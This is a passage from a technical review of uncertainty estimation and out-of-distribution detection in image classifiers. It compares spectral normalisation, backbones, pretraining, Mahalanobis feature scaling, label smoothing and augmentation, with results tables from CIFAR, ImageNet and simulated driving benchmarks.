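| 0.99 | 94.9% | 0.873 | 0.933 |
| 3 | 95.8% | 0.897 | 0.941 |
| 6 | 95.5% | 0.892 | 0.930 |
| 9 | 95.6% | 0.897 | 0.923 |
| No normalisation | 95.5% | 0.902 | 0.956 |

The networks without spectral normalisation had the highest AUROC on both OOD sets. On SVHN, the differences were mostly within the variation between runs. On CIFAR-100, AUROC was clearly lower with limits below 1, by about 0.03. The theory gives a guarantee only for these limits, so meeting its condition here reduced both accuracy and OOD detection. With FashionMNIST as the familiar data and MNIST as the OOD set, AUROC was slightly higher with limits below 1 (0.985 to 0.988, against 0.983 without normalisation), but this difference was also within the variation between runs.

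To separate the effects of residual connections and spectral normalisation, Charpentier and colleagues trained NatPN and DUE on three versions of each network: one with neither, one with residual connections alone, and one with both. They used validation data to choose the spectral normalisation limits, which were 5 for NatPN and 4 for DUE. In a toy problem with two classes that differed only in horizontal position, an unconstrained network could compress the vertical direction, making unfamiliar points far above or below the classes look familiar. Residual connections provided most of the protection against this, and networks with a loose limit behaved much like those with residual connections alone.

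On images, the full combination could improve OOD detection for simple tasks such as MNIST and CIFAR-10. It made no significant difference on CIFAR-100 or on Camelyon, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, and it reduced accuracy on shifted data. Charpentier and colleagues explain this loss of accuracy with coloured digits. A network trained on grey digits doesn't need to encode colour. Forcing it to do so can help it detect unfamiliar inputs, but makes its predictions worse when the colour changes.

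Postels and colleagues varied the strength of the constraint in four methods trained on MNIST. Three of them, DUQ, DDU and SNGP, are designed to preserve distances. MIR instead trains a decoder to reconstruct the image from the features, so that the features retain information that isn't needed for classification. They rotated the test digits by up to 180 degrees and measured how well each method's score ranked correct predictions above wrong ones. The table gives the correlation between this ranking performance and the strength of the constraint.

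| Method | Effect of a larger setting | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUQ | stronger gradient penalty | −0.83 | −0.83 |
| DDU | looser spectral normalisation | −0.30 | −0.43 |
| SNGP | looser spectral normalisation | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| MIR | stronger reconstruction | 0.76 | 0.96 |

The signs of the correlations for DDU and SNGP are ambiguous. The paper labels them as correlations with regularisation strength, but for these two methods a larger setting means a weaker constraint, and the paper doesn't say whether the signs were adjusted for this. If they weren't, looser normalisation went with better results for SNGP and worse results for DDU, and if they were, the reverse is true. Either way, the constraint was related to score quality in opposite directions for the two methods, so tighter normalisation is not better in general.

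For DUQ, stronger penalties clearly went with worse rankings, so the supplement's conclusion that regularisation strength does not influence distance-preserving methods understates the effect. When Postels and colleagues chose the penalty weight by validation loss, the best value was zero, which removes the constraint. DUQ's original experiments found a large benefit from the same penalty on CIFAR-10, but for detecting OOD images rather than ranking errors.

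The experiment is better evidence about spectral normalisation as people commonly use it than about the bi-Lipschitz guarantee, which it does not test. It used a plain network with three hidden layers, and the paper's search for the best DDU and SNGP settings used spectral-norm limits from 1 to 15, all too high to guarantee a lower bound.

MIR's strong positive correlation may not hold on harder data either. Charpentier and colleagues also tried reconstruction and found small improvements on MNIST but none on CIFAR. In their toy problem, features that did not help separate the classes could still collapse completely. Their reconstructed CIFAR images lacked detail, so a decoder can evidently train without forcing the features to keep every detail.

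Spectral normalisation also slows training. Postels and colleagues timed training with a ResNet-50 and found that DDU, which uses it, took 2.26 milliseconds per image, compared with 1.14 for an ordinary softmax network. Given the slower training and the mixed results, it makes sense to start from a residual network and include "no normalisation" among the settings to compare.

### Comparing backbones

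Charpentier and colleagues also trained NatPN and DUE on CIFAR-100 with four backbones: two ResNets, the convolutional network EfficientNetV2-S and the transformer Swin-T. The table gives the AUROC averaged over five OOD sets and five seeds. NatPN's epistemic score is its total evidence, and the predictive score is the entropy of the class probabilities. DUE has only a predictive score.

| Backbone | Weights | NatPN accuracy | NatPN epistemic | NatPN predictive | DUE predictive |
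|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.6 million | 80.3% | 0.818 | 0.875 | 0.880 |
| ResNet-50 | 25.5 million | 84.2% | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.902 |
| EfficientNetV2-S | 21.4 million | 88.4% | 0.895 | 0.878 | 0.894 |
| Swin-T | 28.2 million | 88.0% | 0.902 | 0.859 | 0.899 |

NatPN's epistemic score ranges from 0.818 to 0.902, while DUE's predictive score ranges only from 0.880 to 0.902. This difference partly reflects the type of score, because NatPN's own predictive score varies much less than its epistemic score on the same networks. As in the ImageNet experiment, the score that depends on feature density varies more across networks.

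The better score also depends on the backbone. NatPN's predictive score beats its epistemic score by 0.057 on a ResNet-18 but loses to it by 0.041 on a ResNet-50. A user who chose the predictive score on the ResNet-18 and kept it after upgrading to the ResNet-50 would get slightly worse OOD detection (0.850 instead of 0.875), even though switching to the epistemic score would have improved it.

Scores differ widely between OOD sets, which the averages don't show. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, NatPN's epistemic score was no better than chance with a ResNet-18 (0.506) and reached 0.728 with Swin-T. On Camelyon, all four backbones scored above 0.96.

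Charpentier and colleagues attribute the gains to larger and more expressive networks. Size alone can't explain them, since EfficientNetV2-S has fewer weights than ResNet-50 and does about as well. Pretraining may also contribute. The ResNet-50 figures are identical to those the paper gives elsewhere for a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, so the table probably compares pretrained models rather than architectures alone. *Uncertainty-Aware Image Classification In Biomedical Imaging Using Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Processes* (2026) trained all its networks from scratch and found negligible gains from ResNets deeper than ResNet-18. It also used different data and a different method, but a larger backbone may not improve the estimates for a user without pretrained weights.

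### Feature dimensions, density models and priors

The number of features passed to the head is another architectural choice. More features can carry more information, and Charpentier and colleagues found that adding features gave similar or better accuracy, with the largest gains for NatPN. But each feature adds a dimension, and densities are hard to fit in many dimensions. With too many features, NatPN's training became numerically unstable on Camelyon and its OOD detection got worse, while DUE was less sensitive.

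PostNet has the same difficulty, but more severely. Postels and colleagues report that it needs ten features or fewer to train stably, which is very few for separating 100 classes. Its accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 52%, compared with 61% for an ordinary softmax network.

A more flexible density model can improve uncertainty estimates. When Charpentier and colleagues replaced NatPN's simple normalising flow with a more flexible one, its epistemic AUROC on CIFAR-100 rose from 0.510 to 0.729, a bigger gain than any change of backbone produced in the table above. If a density score performs poorly, the density model is worth checking before the feature extractor.

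The prior had much less influence. For DUE, the prior is mainly the choice of kernel. Charpentier and colleagues tried five kernels, and with each one the average OOD AUROC was about 0.76 on CIFAR-100 and about 0.59 on Camelyon. For NatPN, they varied the entropy weight λ and the number of observations that the default prediction counts as, but neither change consistently improved the results.

One exception was a very large λ, which pulls predictions towards an even split. It did more harm when 10% of the training labels were random than when 20% were, presumably because an even split is further from the truth when the labels are cleaner. These results cover only accuracy, Brier scores and the ranking of inputs, and the absolute level of NatPN's uncertainty can still depend on λ.

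### Transformers

Each transformer layer also adds its output to its input, so the residual argument might seem to carry over. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) derives an upper bound on how much a vision transformer can stretch distances:

∏ (1 + √h · max‖W_V‖ · ‖W_O‖ + ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖),

where the product runs over the layers, h is the number of attention heads, W_V and W_O are weight matrices of the attention step, and W₁ and W₂ are those of the feed-forward step. With 12 layers, 12 heads and all norms equal to 1, each layer contributes a factor of 5.46 and the total is about 700 million. Even this may be too low. The formula omits the matrices that determine how much attention each image patch pays to the others, so it appears to treat the attention weights as fixed, whereas in practice they change with the input.

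Layer normalisation makes a lower bound harder to obtain because it rescales a feature vector to a standard spread, so the vectors h and 2h give essentially the same output. If the normalisation comes after the addition, as in the paper's description, the shortcut can't preserve the difference between them, and the lower bound is zero.

This could explain an odd result for Swin-T. One of the five OOD sets used by Charpentier and colleagues consists of SVHN images with greatly enlarged pixel values, which should be very easy to detect. With NatPN's epistemic score, the other three backbones reached an AUROC of 1.000 on this set, but Swin-T reached only 0.933. That is close to its 0.942 on ordinary SVHN images, as expected if the network is mostly insensitive to input scale. Excluding the rescaled set increases Swin-T's lead over the ResNet-18 from 0.084 to 0.122, so the transformer was the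 best backbone for NatPN on ordinary images despite having no guarantee.

Swin-T is the only transformer in that comparison, and Charpentier and colleagues do not report its results with and without spectral normalisation. The benchmark by Hofman and colleagues also does not show how spectral normalisation affects transformers, because it applies SNGP's normalisation to residual blocks. A hospital that uses a transformer to read X-rays could at least check for the weakness seen in Swin-T by including images with wrongly scaled pixel values in its OOD tests.

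## Choosing the training recipe or pretrained model

Two networks with the same layers can give very different uncertainty estimates, because training determines which features the layers compute. Someone training a network can change one setting at a time and measure the effect, while someone using a pretrained network can only choose among the available ones and adjust how the score uses their features. Pretrained networks usually differ in several settings at once, so comparing them shows how much the recipe matters but rarely which part of it causes the difference.

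### Training the extractor and the head

For NatPN and DUE on CIFAR, Charpentier and colleagues normally trained the feature extractor as an ordinary classifier for 200 epochs, then attached the uncertainty head and trained both parts together for another 20.

One experiment used separate learning rates for the extractor and the head of a ResNet-18, with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and SVHN as the OOD set. This improved NatPN's Brier score and OOD detection, as well as DUE's predictions and uncertainty estimates. One plausible reason is that the head starts untrained while the extractor has already converged, so the same step size rarely suits both.

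The paper's table of default settings lists learning rates of 0.00001 for NatPN's extractor and 0.005 for its head, and 0.0001 for both parts of DUE. A passage in the appendix swaps the two methods' rates for some of the experiments. Because of this discrepancy, tuning both rates on your own validation data is safer than copying the published ones.

They also compared joint training with sequential training, which freezes the extractor and trains only the head. In some runs they added batch normalisation after the extractor or reset the extractor's last layer so that it had to be relearned. The table gives NatPN's results on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18. The OOD columns are AUROCs, and the last of these leaves out the SVHN images with greatly enlarged pixel values, which every variant detected perfectly.

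| Training | Accuracy | Predictive score, five OOD sets | Epistemic score, five OOD sets | Epistemic score, four OOD sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 71.1% | 0.752 | 0.639 | 0.549 |
| Joint, batch normalisation | 71.6% | 0.742 | 0.662 | 0.577 |
| Joint, last layer reset | 71.6% | 0.754 | 0.690 | 0.613 |
| Sequential | 72.0% | 0.751 | 0.535 | 0.419 |
| Sequential, batch normalisation | 72.0% | 0.750 | 0.523 | 0.404 |
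| Sequential, last layer reset | 71.8% | 0.746 | 0.619 | 0.524 |

Joint training raised the epistemic score's AUROC by about 0.10, but accuracy was slightly lower. Without the easy OOD set, plain sequential training did worse than chance. All six variants failed on CelebA's celebrity faces, with an AUROC of at most 0.33.

The predictive score and DUE's score hardly changed, with DUE's averaging between 0.746 and 0.751 across the six variants. As with the choice of backbone, the score that depends on feature density varies the most.

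With a frozen extractor, the density model must fit whatever features the classification loss produced. Joint training lets the features become easier to fit, and resetting the last layer gives an otherwise frozen extractor some of the same flexibility. For NatPN, freezing the extractor makes it harder for training to inflate the evidence by rescaling the features, but here it also led to worse OOD detection.

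The comparison is nearly controlled, since the data, architecture and first stage are the same. However, joint training also gives the extractor 20 extra epochs, so some of the gain could come from longer training.

### What to pretrain on

The next experiment varied the first stage of training. All networks were ResNet-50s that ended with joint training on CIFAR-100. The OOD columns again show AUROCs averaged over five OOD sets.

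| Pretraining data | NatPN accuracy | NatPN epistemic | NatPN predictive | DUE predictive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.5% | 0.858 | 0.799 | 0.800 |
| 10% of CIFAR-100 | 67.3% | 0.785 | 0.681 | 0.724 |
| CIFAR-100 with strong noise | 72.5% | 0.735 | 0.687 | 0.749 |
| CIFAR-100 with weak noise | 75.3% | 0.758 | 0.698 | 0.794 |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.3% | 0.769 | 0.790 | 0.817 |
| ImageNet | 84.2% | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.902 |

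NatPN's epistemic AUROC is 0.769 with pretraining on CIFAR-100 and 0.858 without pretraining, but longer joint training could account for the better result. Charpentier and colleagues increased joint training from 20 to 200 epochs for the networks with no pretraining or with only 10% of the data, to make sure that they converged. The longer training can't be enough on its own, since the 10% networks did poorly on every measure except the epistemic score, where they were still well below the networks with no pretraining.

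The last four rows used the same length of joint training, so they are easier to compare. Adding noise to the pretraining images lowered accuracy and the predictive scores, but its effect on NatPN's epistemic score was about as large as the variation between seeds. Pretraining on ImageNet gave the best average on every measure. ImageNet has far more images and much more variety than CIFAR-100, and the downloaded weights also came with their own training recipe, so the experiment doesn't show how much each difference contributed to the gain.

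CelebA was an exception to the average result. NatPN's epistemic AUROC there was 0.762 without pretraining and 0.648 with ImageNet pretraining. A user who mainly needs to reject one kind of image should compare the candidates on that kind.

### Downloaded networks with the same architecture

*Mahalanobis++*, a 2025 paper by Maximilian Müller and Matthias Hein, tests 44 publicly available ImageNet classifiers. The Mahalanobis score can be computed for each one without retraining. The table shows six of them. The first four are ViT-B/16 transformers, which divide an image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels. All four were pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger dataset with about 21,000 classes, and then fine-tuned on the usual 1,000. The last two columns give the FPR95, averaged over five OOD sets.

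| Network and recipe | Accuracy | Plain score | Score on unit-length features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, augreg | 84.5% | 25.7% | 28.3% |
| ViT-B/16, original | 81.8% | 30.9% | 27.5% |
| ViT-B/16, miil | 84.3% | 47.1% | 30.4% |
| ViT-B/16, augreg2 | 85.1% | 54.2% | 38.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 80.9% | 49.5% | 52.0% |
| ResNet-50, supervised contrastive | 78.7% | 95.5% | 44.5% |

With the plain score, replacing the augreg network with augreg2 would raise accuracy by 0.6 percentage points but more than double the share of OOD images wrongly accepted (FPR95). Both networks were fine-tuned from the same pretrained checkpoint (a saved set of weights), but with different learning rates and augmentations. Fine-tuning alone can therefore change the FPR95 by 28.5 points, although this pair doesn't separate the effect of the learning rate from that of the augmentations. The other two ViT recipes differ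 in more respects.

Supervised contrastive training pulls the features of images from the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart. With this recipe, the plain Mahalanobis score accepted nearly every OOD image. ASH, a score that removes small activations and rescales the rest, did better on the contrastive ResNet-50, with an FPR95 of 40.6% compared with 80.3% on the other ResNet-50. The better of the two scores differed between the networks, so choosing one by testing on only one network would have given the wrong choice for the other.

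### How feature length misleads the Mahalanobis score

The Mahalanobis score assumes that every class has the same Gaussian spread. If this holds, feature vectors from one class should all have nearly the same length when there are many dimensions, which is easy to check. For example, with 1,024 independent features of mean 0 and variance 1, the length averages about 32 and lies between 30.6 and 33.4 about 95% of the time.

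Real features can differ greatly from the Gaussians fitted to them. *Mahalanobis++* examines SwinV2-B, a transformer with 1,024 features and 87.1% accuracy. The lengths of its training features varied much more than the fitted Gaussians predicted, both within and between classes. The distribution was also heavy-tailed, with many more extreme values than a Gaussian would produce.

When classes differ widely in variance, a shared covariance fits most of them poorly, which causes missed detections near tightly clustered classes. The variance of a class in a random direction typically differed from the shared variance by about 50% in SwinV2-B and about 22% in the augreg ViT.

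A short feature vector can get a score that looks familiar even when it points in an unusual direction. A training image's score, measured from its own class mean, averages exactly the number of features, whatever their distribution, so a typical score for SwinV2-B is 1,024. If the class mean nearest the origin had a squared distance of 400 from it, in units of the spread, an input whose features are all zero would score 400 and seem more typical than most training images.

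Suppose also that an OOD image has a squared length of 1,600 and lies at right angles to that class mean. Its score is 1,600 + 400 = 2,000, so a threshold of 1,500 rejects it. Halving its features reduces the first term to 400 and the score to 800, so the image passes. Doubling the original features raises the score to 6,800.

Müller and Hein did this experiment on SwinV2-B by rescaling the features of images from NINCO, a hand-checked set of photographs of objects that aren't in ImageNet. When they doubled the features' length, the score detected every NINCO image. It detected none when they halved the length or shrank the features to zero.

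Images with little variation, such as a plain black square, often produce weak activations and therefore short feature vectors. This explains why a detector that handles difficult photographs can miss images that look nothing like a photograph. SwinV2-B had an FPR95 of at least 10% on ten of 17 tests with synthetic images, and a ViT with CLIP pretraining, which matches images to captions, had one that high on 14.

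Short feature vectors explain the errors on natural photographs less completely. NINCO images tend to have longer feature vectors than ImageNet images, although many NINCO images have short ones. The poor fit of the shared covariance probably contributes to these errors too.

### Scaling features to unit length

The proposed remedy is to divide each feature vector by its length,

ẑ = z / ‖z‖,

before computing the class means, the covariance and the scores. The vectors (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) both become (0.6, 0.8), so an input can no longer pass just because its features are small. The network itself doesn't change.

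This narrowed the range of FPR95 among the four ViTs from 28.5 points to 10.7 and lowered the average FPR95 across all 44 networks from 42.5% to 34.9%. SwinV2-B and the CLIP model no longer failed any of the 17 synthetic tests.

Scaling also brought the classes' variances closer together, and the false alarms spread across more classes. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, the rejected familiar images with SwinV2-B came from 634 of the 1,000 classes before scaling and 728 after it. Random false alarms would affect about 900 classes, so some classes still had a disproportionate number.

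Scaling made the average worse for the ResNet-50 in the table, the augreg ViT and a larger augreg ViT. The augreg features already had consistent lengths and nearly Gaussian distributions, so scaling had little to correct. Dividing by the length also discards any useful information in the length.

For the ResNet-50, scaling reduced the FPR95 from 75.5% to 65.4% on the two OOD sets most similar to ImageNet, but raised it from 32.2% to 43.0% on the three more distant sets. These changes partly cancel in the average. Both versions of the score use the same stored features, so a user can compute both and choose according to the inputs they expect.

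Accuracy would have been a poor guide to choosing among the ViTs. The most accurate one had the highest FPR95 with both scores, and the least accurate one had the lowest after scaling. Across all 44 networks, however, more accurate ones tended to detect OOD images better. In the published figures, the correlation between accuracy and FPR95 is about −0.64 for the plain score and −0.76 for the scaled one. Much of this probably reflects the contrast between large networks with a lot of pretraining data and small ones with little. Accuracy may help narrow a broad list of candidates, but it can't replace testing the score on each recipe.

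### A controlled change in the fine-tuning learning rate

In an earlier study, *How to train your ViT for OOD Detection* (2024), Müller and Hein evaluated 296 vision transformers, including many pairs that started from the same checkpoint and differed only in the fine-tuning learning rate. They measured OOD detection on NINCO and on the synthetic images.

Fourteen of the ViT-B/16 checkpoints came from ImageNet-21k pretraining with the larger of two weight decay settings. (Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero during training.) With a fine-tuning learning rate of 0.01, the plain Mahalanobis score had an FPR95 of at most 1.0% on the synthetic images for all 14. With a rate of 0.03, it was between 27.5% and 83.1%. Each setting has only one training run, but chance can't plausibly explain an effect this large in all 14 pairs.

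Accuracy was a poor indicator of the damage. In one pair, both networks were 83.3% accurate, but their FPR95 on the synthetic images was 0.0% and 27.5%. FPR95 on NINCO was not a much better indicator, because the higher rate raised it by only 2 to 10 points. With the largest logit as the score, the same networks missed at most 2.3% of the synthetic images at either rate, so the damage is specific to how the Mahalanobis score uses the features.

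Other settings interact with the learning rate. With one augmentation setting, a fine-tuning rate of 0.01 and no dropout, the FPR95 on synthetic images was 0.0% for the checkpoint with the larger weight decay and 50.9% for the one with the smaller. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, reduced the 50.9% to 0.6%. More weight decay may therefore help in one recipe but be unnecessary in another.

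Müller and Hein suggest that larger weight decay gives the features a helpful structure during pretraining and that a small learning rate preserves it. But in their results, the 14 checkpoints had an FPR95 of 46% to 93% on the synthetic images before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning must have produced at least part of the good behaviour rather than only preserving it.

They also found that the Mahalanobis score commonly had an FPR95 above 90% on networks with CLIP pretraining. In *Mahalanobis++*, the three CLIP-pretrained networks had an FPR95 of only 27% to 43% on its five OOD sets. Judging by their names, these networks had an additional round of training on a 12,000-class version of ImageNet. They also differ in size, so the type of pretraining is not enough to predict the result.

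### Label smoothing

Recipes that aim for high accuracy often include label smoothing. Instead of a target of 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest, the network trains on

(1 − α) × label + α / K,

where K is the number of classes. With 1,000 classes and α = 0.1, the true class gets a target of 0.9001 and each other class gets 0.0001.

In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) ran a controlled experiment. They trained networks from scratch, varied only the smoothing strength α, and left out augmentations that alter the labels. They trained a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer on ImageNet, and a third network to label street scenes pixel by pixel. They used the largest softmax probability to decide when a network should abstain.

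Smoothing slightly reduced the error rate when the networks answered nearly everything. As the networks abstained more, the smoothed ones soon did worse than the ordinary ones, and stronger smoothing widened the gap. To reach an error rate of 1% on ImageNet, the smoothed networks had to abstain on almost all images. In one street scene, both an ordinary and a smoothed network labelled part of a pavement as road, but only the ordinary one gave that region a high uncertainty.

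The cause lies in how smoothing changes the gradient of the loss, which determines how training adjusts the logits. Compared with ordinary labels, smoothing adds a downward push on the predicted class's logit. Averaged over the possible labels, its size is

α × (1 − P − 1/K),

where P is the probability that the prediction is wrong. With α = 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the push is 0.095 for a prediction with a 5% chance of error and 0.040 for one with a 60% chance. Training therefore suppresses the confidence of good predictions more than that of bad ones, which makes the two harder to tell apart.

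Label smoothing worsens the ranking of inputs by confidence where the network fits the smoothed targets poorly, and no network fits all inputs equally well. With a perfect fit, the predicted probabilities would be (1 − α)p + α/K, which puts inputs in the same order as the true probability p. Smoothing can still improve calibration by lowering confidence overall, so expected calibration error (ECE) may improve while abstention gets worse.

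Xia and colleagues found that normalising the logits after training, so that their size no longer inflates confidence, recovered most or all of the performance lost to label smoothing. This is useful for downloaded networks because label smoothing is so common on ImageNet that papers often don't mention it. The experiment does not show how smoothing affects feature densities or OOD detection.

### Mixup and other augmentations

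Mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels, and CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes the labels in proportion. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 56 ResNet-50 networks, including some trained with each method, and evaluated each network with 21 OOD scores that work on an already trained network. All the networks were trained only on ImageNet, which avoids the risk that a larger pretraining collection already contains the objects a test treats as unfamiliar.

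The table gives the FPR95 for some of the networks, averaged over all 21 scores and four categories of OOD images. Adversarial training uses images with small changes designed to cause errors, so at strength 0 it amounts to ordinary training.

| Recipe | Accuracy | Mean FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Original ResNet-50 recipe | 76.2% | 42.1% |
| Adversarial training, strength 0 | 75.9% | 42.3% |
| AutoAugment | 77.5% | 40.2% |
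| AugMix | 77.6% | 40.8% |
| Mixup | 77.6% | 52.9% |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 58.9% |
| Adversarial training, strength 1 | 70.5% | 51.6% |
| Adversarial training, strength 5 | 56.2% | 71.3% |

AutoAugment and AugMix alter individual images without blending the labels of different classes, and both did slightly better than the original recipe. Mixup and CutMix, which blend labels, did much worse despite equal or higher accuracy. Krumpl and colleagues found that strong regularisation of this kind compresses the features and narrows the range of the largest logits, which increases the overlap between familiar and OOD images.

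The networks came from different research groups, and their recipes differ in more than the augmentation. For example, the AutoAugment network trained for 270 epochs and the AugMix network for 180. The adversarial series is the closest to a controlled comparison, and its FPR95 rose steeply as the training attacks grew stronger. Differences between two ordinary training runs appear small by comparison, judging from the first two rows, but two networks are too few to establish that.

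Transformers may respond differently to augmentation. Müller and Hein found that stronger augmentation generally improved both accuracy and OOD detection in transformers trained only on ImageNet. Transformers usually need more data than convolutional networks, so they may gain more from the added variety than they lose from the way augmentation changes their features.

Among the 56 networks, accuracy and AUROC rose together below the original recipe's 76.2% accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.38, but most networks in this group were adversarially trained. Above 76.2%, the correlation was −0.08. Krumpl and colleagues describe this as a decline, but a correlation this weak is better evidence that accuracy is uninformative in that range than that higher accuracy lowers AUROC.

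### Matching the score to the recipe

Krumpl and colleagues also measured how much different factors contributed to the variation in AUROC. The category of OOD images accounted for 34%. The interaction between network and score, which is how much a score's advantage depends on the network it is applied to, accounted for 21%, more than either the network or the score alone. The interaction's share rose to 33% when they left out the OOD images most similar to ImageNet, on which every score performed poorly.

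SCALE, which adjusts a network's activations before computing an energy score, had the best average rank, but its results varied widely between recipes. Like ASH and several other scores, it performed at or near its best with the original ResNet-50 recipe, which researchers usually use to develop and test such methods. Published rankings from that network may therefore not apply to one trained with a modern recipe.

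GRAM, which compares activation statistics in many layers with those from the training images, ranked second overall and was more consistent. Its AUROC averaged only 0.017 lower on the other networks than on the original one. When a new recipe can't be tested thoroughly, that consistency may matter more than a slightly higher score on a familiar benchmark.

GRAM would not be useful for abstention, however, because its AUROC for separating wrong from right answers on familiar images was 0.50, which is chance. The largest softmax probability reached 0.85. A hospital that needed both OOD detection and abstention would have to add a second score and separately test how well it works with the network's training recipe.

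## Testing on gradually shifting data

A driving network rarely receives an image from an unrelated dataset, but it often must work in rain, at dusk or through a dirty lens. These conditions degrade the image gradually and leave its correct labels unchanged. An operator then needs to know which predictions are wrong, and nearly all predictions may still be right in light rain.

OOD detection doesn't test this. Postels and colleagues point out that a score can detect OOD inputs well without taking the network's predictions into account. Detecting a foreign dataset is also often easier, because photographs of house numbers differ from photographs of animals in many ways at once.

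Suppose a network labels 95 of 100 clear-weather images correctly and 60 of 100 rainy ones. A perfect rain detector scores every rainy image 1 and every clear image 0, so its AUROC for detecting rain is 1. Its AUROC for separating wrong predictions from right ones over all 200 images is 0.75, counting ties as half. This is above chance only because the network makes errors more often in the rain. If every image were rainy, they would all get the same score, and the AUROC for separating wrong predictions from right ones would be 0.5.

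### Measuring how well a score ranks errors

Postels and colleagues tested whether uncertainty scores rank wrong predictions above right ones as the data shift. They call this property calibration, but expected calibration error (ECE) measures a different property. A ranking test works with any score, not only probabilities.

They used two metrics. One is the AUROC for wrong against right predictions. The other, the relative area under the lift curve (rAULC), starts by sorting the N predictions from least to most uncertain. If F_i is the accuracy on the first i predictions and F is the accuracy on all of them, then

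AULC = (1/N) Σ (F_i / F) − 1.

A random ordering has an AULC of about 0. Dividing the AULC by that of a perfect ordering gives the rAULC, which is at most 1 and is negative if the ordering is worse than random. When the loss is the error rate, the rAULC equals one minus the rescaled area under the risk–coverage curve.

With four predictions, one of them wrong, there are four possible cases:

| Place of the wrong prediction | Accuracy on the first 1, 2, 3 and 4 | AULC | rAULC | AUROC |
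|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most uncertain | 1, 1, 1, 3/4 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Third | 1, 1, 2/3, 3/4 | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Second | 1, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 | −0.03 | −0.11 | 0.33 |
| Least uncertain | 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 | −0.36 | −1.44 | 0 |

The AUROC falls by 0.33 at each step, but the rAULC falls by 0.44, then 0.67, then 1.33. The rAULC therefore penalises confident errors most, which suits an operator who plans to act on the most confident predictions.

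### Corrupted photographs

CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C are the CIFAR test images with 15 kinds of artificial corruption, such as noise and motion blur, at five levels of severity. Postels and colleagues trained each method on clean images. For each corruption, they computed both metrics over the clean images and all severities together, then averaged the results over the corruptions and five training runs.

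Two methods in the table need several passes. The ensemble runs ten networks, and Monte Carlo dropout runs one network repeatedly with random parts switched off. DCU pretrains its features with a contrastive loss, which teaches the network to tell individual images apart, and then fits a density to those features.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C, AUROC | CIFAR-10-C, rAULC | CIFAR-100-C, AUROC | CIFAR-100-C, rAULC |
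|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.708 | 0.762 | 0.596 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.766 | 0.788 | 0.623 |
| DUQ | 0.773 | 0.614 | no convergence | no convergence |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.441 | 0.635 | 0.339 |
| MIR | 0.790 | 0.697 | 0.726 | 0.514 |
| DCU | 0.794 | 0.706 | 0.750 | 0.558 |
| PostNet | 0.784 | 0.676 | 0.743 | 0.603 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.866 | 0.829 | 0.818 | 0.726 |
| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.833 | 0.824 | 0.713 |

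SNGP was the only single-pass method to beat plain softmax entropy on every measure. DDU was clearly the worst, even though combining the severities should have favoured density scores like DDU's, because a score that only detects corruption still gets some credit, as the rain detector did.

However, DDU also did badly here at detecting OOD inputs, the task it was designed for. With SVHN as the OOD set, its AUROC was 0.663 ± 0.073, whereas Mukhoti and colleagues reported 0.979. The two groups used different networks and training recipes. Postels and colleagues' ordinary classifier reached only 88.2% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10, compared with 96.0% for Mukhoti and colleagues' classifier. Postels and colleagues' DDU also used 100 features instead of 640, and it scored each input by its most likely Gaussian rather than by the whole mixture. Some of DDU's poor error ranking may therefore come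 from this setup rather than from the use of density.

DCU is better evidence against density scores because it detected out-of-distribution images better than the ensemble did, yet ranked errors on corrupted CIFAR-10 images much worse than the ensemble and about as well as softmax entropy. Its detection AUROC was 0.992 on SVHN and 0.921 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.937 and 0.758 for the ensemble.

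### Street scenes and simulated driving

Postels and colleagues then applied some of the methods to semantic segmentation, in which the network labels every pixel. Cityscapes-C adds the same corruptions to photographs of city streets. For a more realistic shift, they built CARLA-C with a driving simulator. They trained the networks on midday scenes from four simulated towns, then lowered the sun from 90 degrees above the horizon to 5 degrees below it, using smaller steps near sunset, when the light changes fastest. They also increased the rain in four steps.

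| Method | Cityscapes-C, AUROC | Cityscapes-C, rAULC | CARLA-C, AUROC | CARLA-C, rAULC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.815 | 0.737 | 0.854 | 0.818 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.759 | 0.853 | 0.813 |
| DDU | 0.731 | 0.542 | 0.467 | −0.038 |
| MIR | 0.729 | 0.564 | 0.744 | 0.619 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.846 | 0.785 | 0.843 | 0.730 |
| Ensemble | 0.835 | 0.751 | 0.863 | 0.812 |

On CARLA-C, the most realistic of the four tests, softmax entropy took the least compute and was about as good as any other score. The ensemble had the highest AUROC but a lower rAULC than softmax entropy. SNGP was marginally behind softmax entropy on both metrics, although the paper says that SNGP consistently outperforms it. DDU's density gave a misclassified pixel a higher uncertainty than a correctly classified one in only 46.7% of pairs, slightly below the 50% expected by chance.

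In the paper's example images with the sun below the horizon, every network shown labelled most of the sky as building. The softmax network was the most confident in this error, and its uncertainty was high only near the edges of objects. SNGP, MIR and Monte Carlo dropout gave the mislabelled areas higher uncertainty. A driving system that relied on softmax entropy could therefore rank pixels well on average and still miss a large error in the dark.

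Mukhoti and colleagues found the opposite ranking on Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs with pixel labels. They measured the share of confident pixel predictions that were right, the share of wrong predictions flagged as uncertain, and a combination of the two. DDU beat softmax entropy, Monte Carlo dropout and a three-network ensemble on all three measures. In one photograph, DDU's density was low across a whole mislabelled region, while softmax entropy was high only along the edges.

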